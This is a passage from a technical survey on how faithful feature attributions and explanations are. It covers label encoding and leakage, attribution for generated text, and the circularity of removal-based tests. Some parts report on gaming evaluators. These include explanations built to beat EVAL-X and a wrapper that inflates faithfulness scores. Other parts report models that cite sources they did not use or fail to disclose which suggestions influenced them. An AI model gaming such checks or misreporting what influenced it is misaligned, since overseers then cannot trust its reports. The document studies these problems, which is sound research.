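The gap is larger than the margin of error only on the retina photographs, where REAL-X came second to last. Jethani and colleagues also consider class-dependent methods legitimate for explaining the same class for every input. For example, a chemist who wants to know which parts of molecules help stop a bacterium growing can explain the class "inhibits growth" every time, and the choice of class then reveals nothing because it never varies. Showing negative scores alongside positive ones would also help, since the problem comes from displaying only the top of the ranking.

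### Getting past the evaluator

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to beat EVAL-X with explanations that deliberately encode the output. They used a film review classifier with 92.5 per cent accuracy, and counted a method as caught if its accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10 per cent below its ordinary accuracy.

Their first method takes the classifier's answer and highlights the tokens in the review that are most typical of reviews with that label, based on how often each token occurs under each label in the training data. It uses no information about how the classifier reached its answer. With 10 highlighted tokens, accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7 per cent, which was enough to pass, and with 100 it was 92.4 per cent. The second method searches for a token that makes the evaluator return the desired label. With access to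 the evaluator, this works perfectly, even with one token. Without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and took a majority vote, and the method passed with 50 tokens or more.

The first method shows a limit of EVAL-X more than a mistake in it. Tokens such as "terrible" do predict a bad review, and EVAL-X correctly reflects that. But it measures whether the shown features predict the label, and a classifier may have relied on entirely different features. Hsia and colleagues also put a wrapper around the classifier that inflated its scores on two common removal tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, without changing its predictions on ordinary reviews.

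### Defining encoding

These disputes were hard to settle without an agreed definition. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply one. Let $v$ be the set of features shown, $a$ their values, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the explainer chose exactly that set. An explainer encodes if, for some explanations that it really gives,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a, E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

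The right-hand side is the probability of the label given only the values shown, and the left-hand side also takes into account that the explainer chose to show them. For the program that highlights first and last words, the left-hand side is 100 per cent and the right-hand side is 50 per cent. If the two sides are always equal, the explanation reveals nothing about the label beyond what the shown values reveal.

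The definition also covers explanations that encode the answer while appearing to give a reason for it. One of the paper's examples is a review of the form "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explainer may use "not great" to determine that the reviewer disliked the film, then highlight "terrible" because that word is more strongly associated with bad reviews. The highlight looks sensible even though "terrible" describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

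Puli and colleagues show why EVAL-X can score an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. Take three coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. The label equals $a$ 90 per cent of the time when $c = 1$, and equals $b$ 90 per cent of the time when $c = 0$. An explainer that may show only one coin shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Seeing $a = 1$ on its own makes a label of 1 only 70 per cent likely, because $a$ is irrelevant half the time. But the explainer shows $a$ only when it is relevant, so the label is 1 in 90 per cent of the cases where it shows $a = 1$. An evaluator that has never seen the code therefore still predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time. Random masks stop the evaluator from learning a code, but they do not stop the explainer from using features that it doesn't show.

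The average log-probability of the correct label under EVAL-X is about −0.44 for this explainer. It is about −0.69, no better than guessing, for an explainer that always shows $c$, even though that explainer encodes nothing. An explainer that shows $c$ together with the relevant coin gets about −0.33. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible explanation under EVAL-X never encodes, but the guarantee disappears if a limit on the number of features rules out that explanation, and people usually want short explanations.

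Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\right]$$

The penalty measures how much the explainer's choice reveals about the label once the shown values are known, and it is zero exactly when the explainer does not encode. With $\alpha$ set to 20, the penalty for the three coins is about 2, which lowers the encoding explainer's score to roughly −2.5.

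They also tried it on pictures divided into quarters, with coloured patches on the left and two photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The colour determined which photograph set the label.

| What the explainer shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that sets the label | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
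| Only the photograph that sets the label | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The quarter that best supports the likelier label | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A quarter whose position stands for the likelier label | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two encoding explanations above the non-encoding one that always shows the lower photograph. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69, and no non-encoding explanation can score below that if the estimates are accurate. The estimates could be wrong because STRIPE-X relies on several trained networks, and it multiplies any error in the penalty by twenty.

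When REAL-X could select only one quarter, it selected the photograph that determined the label and left out the colour in every picture. This is consistent with its success in finding control flow features in 2021, when it could select several features. Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 when they asked it to judge film reviews and pick out every word its judgement depended on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the model picked the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

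### Explainers that cannot leak

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, use nearly the same condition as Puli and colleagues but call it label leakage. They also define feature leakage, where the selection reveals the values of hidden features. Suppose the label is the sum of two coin tosses. An explainer shows the first coin for (1, 1), the second for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). Each case looks different, so a reader who knows the selection rule can recover both coins and the label from at most one visible coin.

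They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. They tested existing methods on a problem with ten yes-or-no features, for which they calculated the best accuracy a leak-free selector could reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that accuracy, so all four leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the formula for the label uses all ten.

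An alternative method, SUWR, reveals features step by step and never hides a feature once it is revealed. At each step, it either stops or chooses another feature to reveal, using only the values already revealed. The values of hidden features therefore cannot affect the selection. In one example, SUWR recognised a pair of trousers from two small patches of the picture, and a proof guarantees that its predictor used nothing else.

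One drawback of SUWR is that it has to choose its first feature without seeing any of the input, so it must begin with the same feature, or the same random choice among features, every time. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when any value of one feature can occur with any value of another. In that case, an explainer that may show only one feature can't adapt to the input at all. By this standard, highlighting the most important word in a review always leaks information if the explainer had to read the other words to find it. That standard is sensible for a model that predicts from the selected features alone, as SUWR does. It is too strict for a heat map of an ordinary classifier, which uses the whole review, as long as readers know that the unhighlighted words may have mattered too.

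*Hide&Seek* (2026) tries to remove the code by disguising the gaps. It fills in hidden features with values drawn from their distribution given the shown ones:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{hidden}} \sim p(x_{\text{hidden}} \mid x_{\text{shown}})$$

The completed input should then look like any other, so the predictor can't tell which features the selector hid. This prevents codes based on position. However, the derivation treats the set of shown features as fixed, while a selector chooses the set after reading the input. If the input is ten coin tosses, a selector could show a single 1 for "positive" and a single 0 for "negative". The completed inputs would contain 5.5 ones on average in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so the predictor could still pick up some of the message from the values.

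The same problem affects models meant to explain their own predictions. A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on concepts that people can name, such as "has wings", and then predicts the label from those scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes how a score can carry information about the label that is unrelated to its concept, without any loss of accuracy that would reveal the problem. To measure this leakage, the paper takes the concepts least correlated with the label and compares how well the label can be predicted from the model's scores for them and from their true values. If the model's scores predict the label better, the difference counts as leakage.

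### Guessing the output from the explanation

Leakage also threatens studies of simulatability. If the explanation was made from the output that people have to predict, a correct guess may show only that they could read the output off it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this in explanations written as sentences. Their simulator is a copy of T5 trained to predict another model's output $\hat{y}$ from the input $x$, the explanation $\hat{e}$, or both. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can guess the output from the explanation alone. Within the leaking and the non-leaking explanations separately, they measure how much the explanation improves on guessing from the input:

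$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, k_i = k} \left( \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i] \right), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and $k_i$ is 1 if explanation $i$ leaks. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent, while the other 10 lower it from 50 to 40. The average gain over all 100 is 35 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is (40 − 10)/2, or 15.

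Hase and colleagues do not regard leaking as a fault in itself. They estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85 per cent of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 97 per cent of the time on a set of sentence pairs. For example, "If you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" gives away the answer "exhaustion", but it also gives a reason. They found that models given the output before writing their explanation scored higher than models that saw only the input, and one came close to the score of human explanations. Explanations could therefore be useful even when the model started from the output.

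Their notion of leaking is broader than encoding. If a heat map highlights "masterpiece", the simulator can guess "positive" from that word alone, so the map leaks. But the map does not encode if the word is equally strong evidence for "positive" regardless of who chose it. The adjusted score also requires both leaking and non-leaking explanations. Every explanation from the program that highlights first and last words would leak, so the non-leaking group would be empty and the score undefined.

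Defenders of heat maps can reply that the maps leak much less of the answer than written explanations do. A heat map adds no words, and gradient and erasure methods aren't trained to pass information to a predictor, as L2X's selector is. People would also have to work out for themselves any code the maps contained. In Yin and Neubig's user study, even the best explanations raised students' accuracy by only about four percentage points, so any answers the maps leaked barely helped the students.

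That reply works against secret codes, but less well against the selective evidence that *Don't be fooled* describes, which needs no code. A map for "positive" that shows only the favourable words makes "positive" look likely to anyone who reads them. Signed scores can reveal the answer even more directly. A reader of the toy classifier's scores for "dog" rather than "cat" can just check whether their total is positive, without considering fur or snouts. A fair study could show each reader the maps for both candidate outputs, on the same scale and without their totals, so that the choice of map doesn't reveal the answer.

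## What changes when the model's own words are part of its input?

Each token of a language model's reply becomes part of the input for the next token, so the input can contain the model's own answer. An attribution for the final answer may therefore credit an earlier sentence that already contained that answer. An image classifier's answer can leak into a heat map through the choice of pixels, but the answer is never in the photograph.

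An attribution that credits the model's own earlier words can be faithful. Suppose a user says that Ann has 17 boxes of 3 pens and asks how many pens she has. If the model has written "17 × 3 = 51, so the answer is", it will probably write "51" next mainly because "51" is already there. But this explanation shows the user only that the model repeated itself, not how the question led to the answer.

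### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the person computing them makes five choices, which together form an Attribution Contract. Their initials spell SCOPE.

| Choice | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | A logit, a probability or a log-probability |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | Nothing, or the words already written |
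| Output | The target | One token, or a whole passage |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, or by repeated refinement |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the earlier words |

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If an attribution method can credit every earlier token for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely next. If the same method can credit only the prompt, most of the credit goes to "black".

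When the French words are held fixed, they stay in the input and still affect the prediction. But integrated gradients gives them a score of exactly zero, because they have the same values in the baseline as in the real input.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document does not contain. A developer runs an attribution for the invented words and finds that nearly all the credit goes to the words just before them rather than to the document. The document may still have played a part. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit to the model's own words as if it settled what the prompt did. The developer should hold the summary fixed up to the invented words and let only the document receive credit. The choice of attribution affects the repair, because the first points to how the model continues its own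 text and the second to a passage in the source.

Nguyen ran integrated gradients on OLMoE, an open language model, as it answered 120 questions in at most 16 tokens each. When every earlier token could receive attribution, the model's own words received 29 per cent, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting markers, much of it to the one that opens the text. When Nguyen held the model's words fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the first, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

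Other choices reorder the tokens just as much. Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit, with everything else unchanged, gave a correlation of 0.57. The percentages are also rough, because integrated gradients did not satisfy completeness on this model. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can switch abruptly between the baseline and the real input, which gradients do not capture. With 200 steps, the sum of the attributions typically differed from the true change in score by 47 per cent. Keeping the selection fixed cut the error to 17 per cent.

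Fixing the earlier words avoids the fallacy but understates the prompt's influence. Once "17 × 3 = 51" is in place, the prompt adds little to the prediction of the second "51", so the prompt's scores will be small, even though the model could not have written the multiplication without the prompt. A full measure of the prompt's influence must also include its effect through the model's own words.

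### Sending the credit back to the prompt

One remedy is to explain the whole reply at once, as *DeltaTrace* does. The reply's log-probability is a sum with one term per token. The boxes and pens hardly affect the term for the second "51", but they strongly affect the term for the first, and the sum includes both. On six tasks that hide a few relevant sentences among distractors, *DeltaTrace* found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace, which follows influence back through the generated text for a limited number of steps. But each prompt word gets one score for the entire reply, which does not separate its effect on the answer from its effect on the reasoning.

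Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the credit for a chosen part of the reply instead. Their method, CAGE, first runs an ordinary attribution for every sentence the model wrote, with both the prompt and the earlier sentences eligible. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each sentence's incoming credit adds up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table, the total influence is

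$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ those that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. Suppose that in the pens example the multiplication gets half its credit from each sentence of the prompt, and the answer gets 0.9 from the multiplication and 0.1 directly from "Ann has 17 boxes".

| Credit for the answer | "Ann has 17 boxes" | "Each box holds 3 pens" |
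|---|---|---|
| Direct influence only | 0.1 | 0 |
| CAGE | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

If only direct influence is counted, the number of pens in a box appears irrelevant. Walker and Ewetz found that the usual methods make this mistake because they discard any credit that goes to generated text. They tested CAGE on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and counted a necessary sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE covered more sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average relative gain of 40 per cent. The largest gain was from 0.20 to 0.46. Methods based on integrated gradients gained much less, and sometimes lost slightly. The measure rewards evenly spread credit, which probably favours CAGE somewhat, because passing credit through many sentences tends to even it out.

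CAGE's simplifications also limit what its scores can show. It drops negative scores, so a sentence that counted against the answer looks unimportant. Every row adds up to 1, so all the credit eventually reaches the prompt, even when a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France" gets its content mostly from the model's training.

The number of paths included can matter a great deal. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) uses nearly the same sum for models that reason about images, but weights longer paths differently. In one example, the crucial evidence was an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, and using only the strongest path through the reasoning ranked it 51st. Adding up every path, including weak ones through words such as "wearing" and "badge", ranked it second.

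Conversations with software agents have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) describe an airline agent that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim rests on the customer's health reason and an insurance field the agent had looked up much earlier, but a single attribution gives its highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Tang and colleagues call this provenance collapse. Their method repeats the attribution on each earlier turn it finds until it reaches text the model did not write. On 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 per cent to 82–94 per cent, depending on the model.

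Many of those conversations came from GPT-4.1, whose internals are not public, so the attributions came from smaller open models run on the transcripts. The results help with checking a claim because they show where a reader could find the information behind it, but they are weaker evidence about what GPT-4.1 used.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) explains one token at a time. It scores each earlier token by multiplying two measures. The first is how much information flows from that token to the target through the layers. The second combines the curvature of the target's log-probability with the effect of masking the earlier token. The curvature term picks up influence that a near-zero gradient misses. HETA follows influence through the network's layers but does not carry credit back through the model's earlier outputs.

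HETA's main test also avoids the issue. Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a science passage that answers a question, and explained only the first token of the answer, before the model had written anything. HETA credited the science passage more reliably than nine other methods did. The size of its lead is hard to judge because the test score, as they define it, cannot exceed 1, yet HETA's reported scores run from 4.25 to 5.10.

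### Which reasoning steps matter

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and people often want to know which steps mattered, regardless of how much those steps depend on the prompt. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called AttriCoT. It splits the prompt and the reply into units such as sentences, removes each one in turn, and records how the log-probability of every later unit changes. It then fits a linear model whose coefficients estimate how much each unit contributed to each later one. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units.

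They compared it with a similar masking method from *Thought Anchors* (2025) and with asking the model to rank the steps itself. The score below is the drop in a later unit's log-probability when the highest-ranked earlier units are removed, so higher is better. The problems are school mathematics questions.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
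|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Masking from *Thought Anchors* | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking the model itself | 107 | 118 | 61 | 67 |

AttriCoT has an advantage on this test because it calculates its scores by the same kind of deletion the test uses, which is a general problem with removal tests. This advantage cannot explain why the models ranked their own steps so poorly, since the masking method, which measures a different quantity, also beat them easily.

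*Thought Anchors* also used resampling, a method that takes more compute, in which the model writes its reasoning again from a given point. In two models, sentences that made plans or managed uncertainty mattered more than sentences that did calculations or recalled facts. Resampling and deletion can disagree. If we remove a sentence containing a multiplication and the model would redo it, resampling shows that the sentence made little difference to the outcome, even if the sentence greatly raised the probability of the exact words that followed. Deletion is better for explaining the text a user has in front of them, while resampling is better for finding out whether the model would have reached the same outcome anyway.

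Wei and colleagues also tracked how much each step depended on the prompt rather than on earlier steps. Dependence on the prompt was high at the start, fell as the reasoning developed, and usually rose again between the middle and the last fifth. They suggest that models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but they have not yet tested this.

### When there is no next token

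A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps rather than writing from left to right, so an attribution cannot take the next token as its target. Nguyen distinguishes three questions about such a model when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris": what led to a particular half-finished version, which of the steps committed the model to Paris, and which words of the prompt account for the finished answer.

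Aswal and Hudelot (2026) adapted integrated gradients to this setting in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*. At each step, they keep the words filled in so far, compare the network's activations with and without the prompt, and attribute the change in those words' log-probability. Repeating this across layers and steps shows when each part of the prompt had its effect.

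In one test, a model with 355 million parameters had to follow a chain of invented facts to choose between two options. Aswal and Hudelot attributed the difference between the scores of the right and wrong options. On the 286 questions the model got right, support for the right option was concentrated on the facts in the correct chain. The concentration was nearly the same on the 69 questions it got wrong, so its mistakes did not come from relying on the wrong facts. In another test, the model filled in the missing sentence of a story. In the early steps, its reliance on the surrounding sentences was unrelated to the quality of the result, but the relation grew as the sentence took shape. These findings are about one small model, and Aswal and Hudelot present the method as a first check that takes little compute, to run before experiments that change the network's internal states.

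Their method does not completely remove self-attribution. It keeps the filled-in words fixed, but in deeper layers the activations at those positions contain information from the prompt, so the method attributes part of the prompt's influence to the model's own words.

### Citations added to a finished answer

A language model can also write its own explanation, most commonly a citation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) separate two requirements for a good citation. The document must support the statement, and the model must have relied on the document when making it. If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then looks for a document that agrees and cites it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation.

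Researchers tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from its answers that it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a model that cites the altered document has probably just matched the words.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
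|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57 per cent of citations being unfaithful, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57 per cent is the rate at which one model cited altered documents of one type, and some of those documents may already have been reasonable sources. The experiment also tests only how the model chose its citations, not whether the original documents had shaped its answer. It does show that a matching phrase in a relevant document is often enough to get the document cited, so citations are poor evidence of where an answer came from.

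### Training a model to report what influenced it

When a model agrees with a user's suggestion, the user cannot tell whether the suggestion changed its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose such influence. They asked each question once with a suggested answer, then four times without it. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer at most once in the four runs without it. It counted as not influential if the model rejected it or gave that answer in at least three of those runs. The models had to end each reply by naming the information they had relied on, or "none".

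The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often a model credits a suggestion that influenced it, and how often it correctly gives no credit to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.50, and eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited only 1 to 31 per cent of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent, but also 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

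Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models with a method called CREDIT. It keeps the reasoning and answer from a model's own reply and rewrites only the last line to match the results of the repeated runs.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.85 |

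Training Qwen3 8B on the same examples with the last lines shuffled left its accuracy at 0.50, so it had learned more than the format from the unshuffled examples. Training it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning raised accuracy in the reasoning to 0.74, but accuracy in the final answer, which is normally all that users see, stayed at 0.50.

Part of the improvement does not require self-knowledge. A model rarely gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggested it, so a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the model agrees with it scores 0.76 to 0.89. The harder test includes only replies that agree with the suggestion, where this rule is no better than chance. Qwen3 8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on this test. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the models observe their own reasoning, and the remaining improvement could come from learning which questions a model is likely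 to know the answer to.

The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. Training on suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and other AI systems' answers also helped Qwen3 8B with claims of expertise, which the training had not included. It did not help with notes in the system prompt. Training on suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of tool results, lowering its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.53.

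The reports can also conflict with the reasoning. Models often draft the last line while they reason, and CREDIT does not change that draft. After training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26 per cent of replies that contained one, up from 2 per cent before.

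## What do tests that remove features measure, and can they be circular?

Advantages like AttriCoT's on a test that deletes reasoning steps are common, because most tests of faithfulness remove the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. In the simplest case, no other method can score higher than one that calculates its own scores by removing features.

### The standard measures

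Let $s(x)$ be the score that a test tracks, usually the probability of the model's answer. Let $A$ be the features that an explanation ranks highest, $x_{\setminus A}$ the input without those features, and $x_A$ the input with nothing else. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text classifiers, introduced two measures:

$$\text{comp}(A) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus A}), \qquad \text{suff}(A) = s(x) - s(x_A)$$

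Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when we delete the features in $A$, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when we keep only those features, so lower is better. Researchers usually calculate both for several sizes of $A$ and average the results.

Deletion and insertion curves are more common for images. A deletion curve tracks the score while a program removes pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. A good explanation gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Each area is just the average height of its curve, so with averages over every size of $A$ and the same way of removing features,

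$$\text{deletion area} = s(x) - \overline{\text{comp}}, \qquad \text{insertion area} = s(x) - \overline{\text{suff}}$$

Many papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is average comprehensiveness minus average sufficiency.

All of these measures use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses the size of the scores. It subtracts a random change $I$ from the input, predicts the effect from the attribution $R$, and takes the average squared error:

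$$\text{INFD}(R) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\sum_i R_i I_i - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

The toy classifier's "dog" logit is 3 fur + 2 snout. An attribution of 3 for fur and 2 for snout predicts every change in the logit exactly, so its infidelity is 0.

### Erasure on a one-feature test

Suppose that $A$ contains a single feature $i$. Then

$$\text{comp}(\{i\}) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

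which is the formula for the erasure score. The feature with the highest erasure score is by definition the one whose removal lowers $s$ the most, so no method can beat erasure on this test if both use the same score and remove features in the same way. Infidelity has the same problem when each change $I$ removes one feature. Erasure then predicts every drop without error, because its scores are those drops. A method that scored each feature by the output it supports on its own would win the one-feature sufficiency test just as surely.

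Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that erasure also gets the best possible result on two related tests. One checks whether removing the top word changes the classifier's answer, and the other checks whether the scores rank the words in the same order as the drops. (With three or more outputs, the result for the first test can fail, because the word that lowers the answer's probability most may not be the one that lets a rival overtake it.)

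Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argued that every removal test is an attribution method in disguise, so a good result shows only that two attribution methods agree. They compared three methods on a classifier of film reviews. Erasure deletes a word, Marg replaces it with words that a language model considers likely in its place, and HEDGE keeps a span of words and replaces the rest with padding. By changing how the test altered the text, they could make any of the three win. Higher scores are better:

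| What the test does | Erasure | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the highest-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the highest-ranked words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces the lowest-ranked words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Ju and colleagues concluded that nobody should use these tests to compare attribution methods. The table supports the weaker conclusion that a comparison is unfair if the test alters the input in the same way as one of the competing methods. Erasure, which removes one feature at a time, can lose on a test that removes several at once. Suppose a classifier's score is 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb", plus 0.2 if it contains "music". For a review with all three words, deleting "great" or "superb" alone changes nothing, so erasure ranks "music" first. The Shapley values are 0.5 each for "great" and "superb",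 and 0.2 for "music".

| Order of removal | Drop after 1 word | After 2 words | After 3 words | Average, counting 0 for no words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: music, great, superb | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Shapley: great, superb, music | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.55 |

Erasure scores highest on the one-word test, and Shapley values score highest on average comprehensiveness. The circularity is exact when the test removes one feature and weakens as the test removes more.

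### Searching for the best possible score

If a high score on a removal test is what makes an explanation good, we could skip the attribution methods and search directly for the explanation with the highest score. Zhou and Shah did this for a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. They searched for the word ranking with the highest average comprehensiveness minus average sufficiency. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has too many possible rankings to try them all, so they used a beam search. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries each remaining word in second place, and so on until it has ranked every word.

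They compared the result with standard methods, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly shortened versions of the text. The last two columns show tests that the search did not optimise for.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Words removed before the answer changes (low is good) | Answer changes without the top word (high is good) |
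|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Erasure | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 3.4% |

As the theorem implies, erasure is best in the last column, but it has worse average comprehensiveness than LIME and Shapley values. The search took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one partial ranking at each step took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on both targets.

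The search might exploit quirks of the classifier, for example by finding a word whose deletion happens to have a large effect in one particular fragment of the sentence. Zhou and Shah tested this by adding random noise to the rankings, so that words swapped places. The search's scores fell slightly faster than the other methods' on some measures but remained the best even when many words had moved. Zhou and Shah also ran a test with a known right answer, in which they planted words that determined the label and checked whether each method found them. The search did about as well as the other methods.

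A good result on several removal tests is weaker support than it looks, because the tests share the same basic design. Another test restores the words from least to most important and checks whether the classifier's score rises steadily. Random rankings beat every method on this test, and Zhou and Shah traced the result to a flaw in the test.

Four years later, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings that do well on insertion and deletion curves. To their knowledge, nobody had optimised these curves directly, but Zhou and Shah's target is the same quantity for text. Ra-NEM uses the internal activations of an image classifier to rank every pixel. During training, a program keeps the top $k$ pixels for a random $k$, fills the rest with black, blur or noise, and rewards Ra-NEM if the classifier still gives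 its original answer a high probability. The trained network explains an image in a few milliseconds.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM had the best average insertion area minus deletion area, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image. This is unsurprising, because Ra-NEM was trained on the quantity that the test measures. It is more surprising that Ra-NEM came only fifth on one of the classifiers, VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking without testing it on the image being explained. When they randomised the classifiers' weights, Ra-NEM's maps had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the originals. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the main result, because Ra-NEM was not trained for this test.

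Zhou and Shah describe a "duality" of definition and evaluation. Any test defines an explanation, the one that scores highest on it, and any attribution method defines a test, which scores explanations by how close they come to the method's own answer. Gradients would score highest on a test defined by gradients, but that would not show that they are good explanations. Researchers accept removal tests more readily because the effect of removing a feature is of interest in itself. But if that effect is what matters, researchers can search directly for the explanation with the highest score, and they have little reason to invent other methods and hope that they come close. Zhou and Shah would prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people do something, such as discover that a model relies on a spurious feature.

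### Which score the test tracks

The measured effect of removing features from the toy classifier depends on the choice of $s$. The image has both fur and a snout, and the logits are 3 fur + 2 snout for "dog", 3 fur for "cat" and 0 for "car".

| Feature removed | "Dog" logit | "Dog" probability | Lead of "dog" logit over "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.876 | 2 |
| Fur | 2 | 0.787 | 2 |
| Snout | 3 | 0.488 | 0 |

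Removing fur lowers the logit by 3 and removing the snout lowers it by 2, so an explanation that ranks fur first does better on a test that uses the logit. But removing fur lowers the probability by 0.089 and removing the snout lowers it by 0.388, so an explanation that ranks the snout first does better on a test that uses the probability. Erasure therefore does better on either test when it uses the same score as the test than when it uses the other score.

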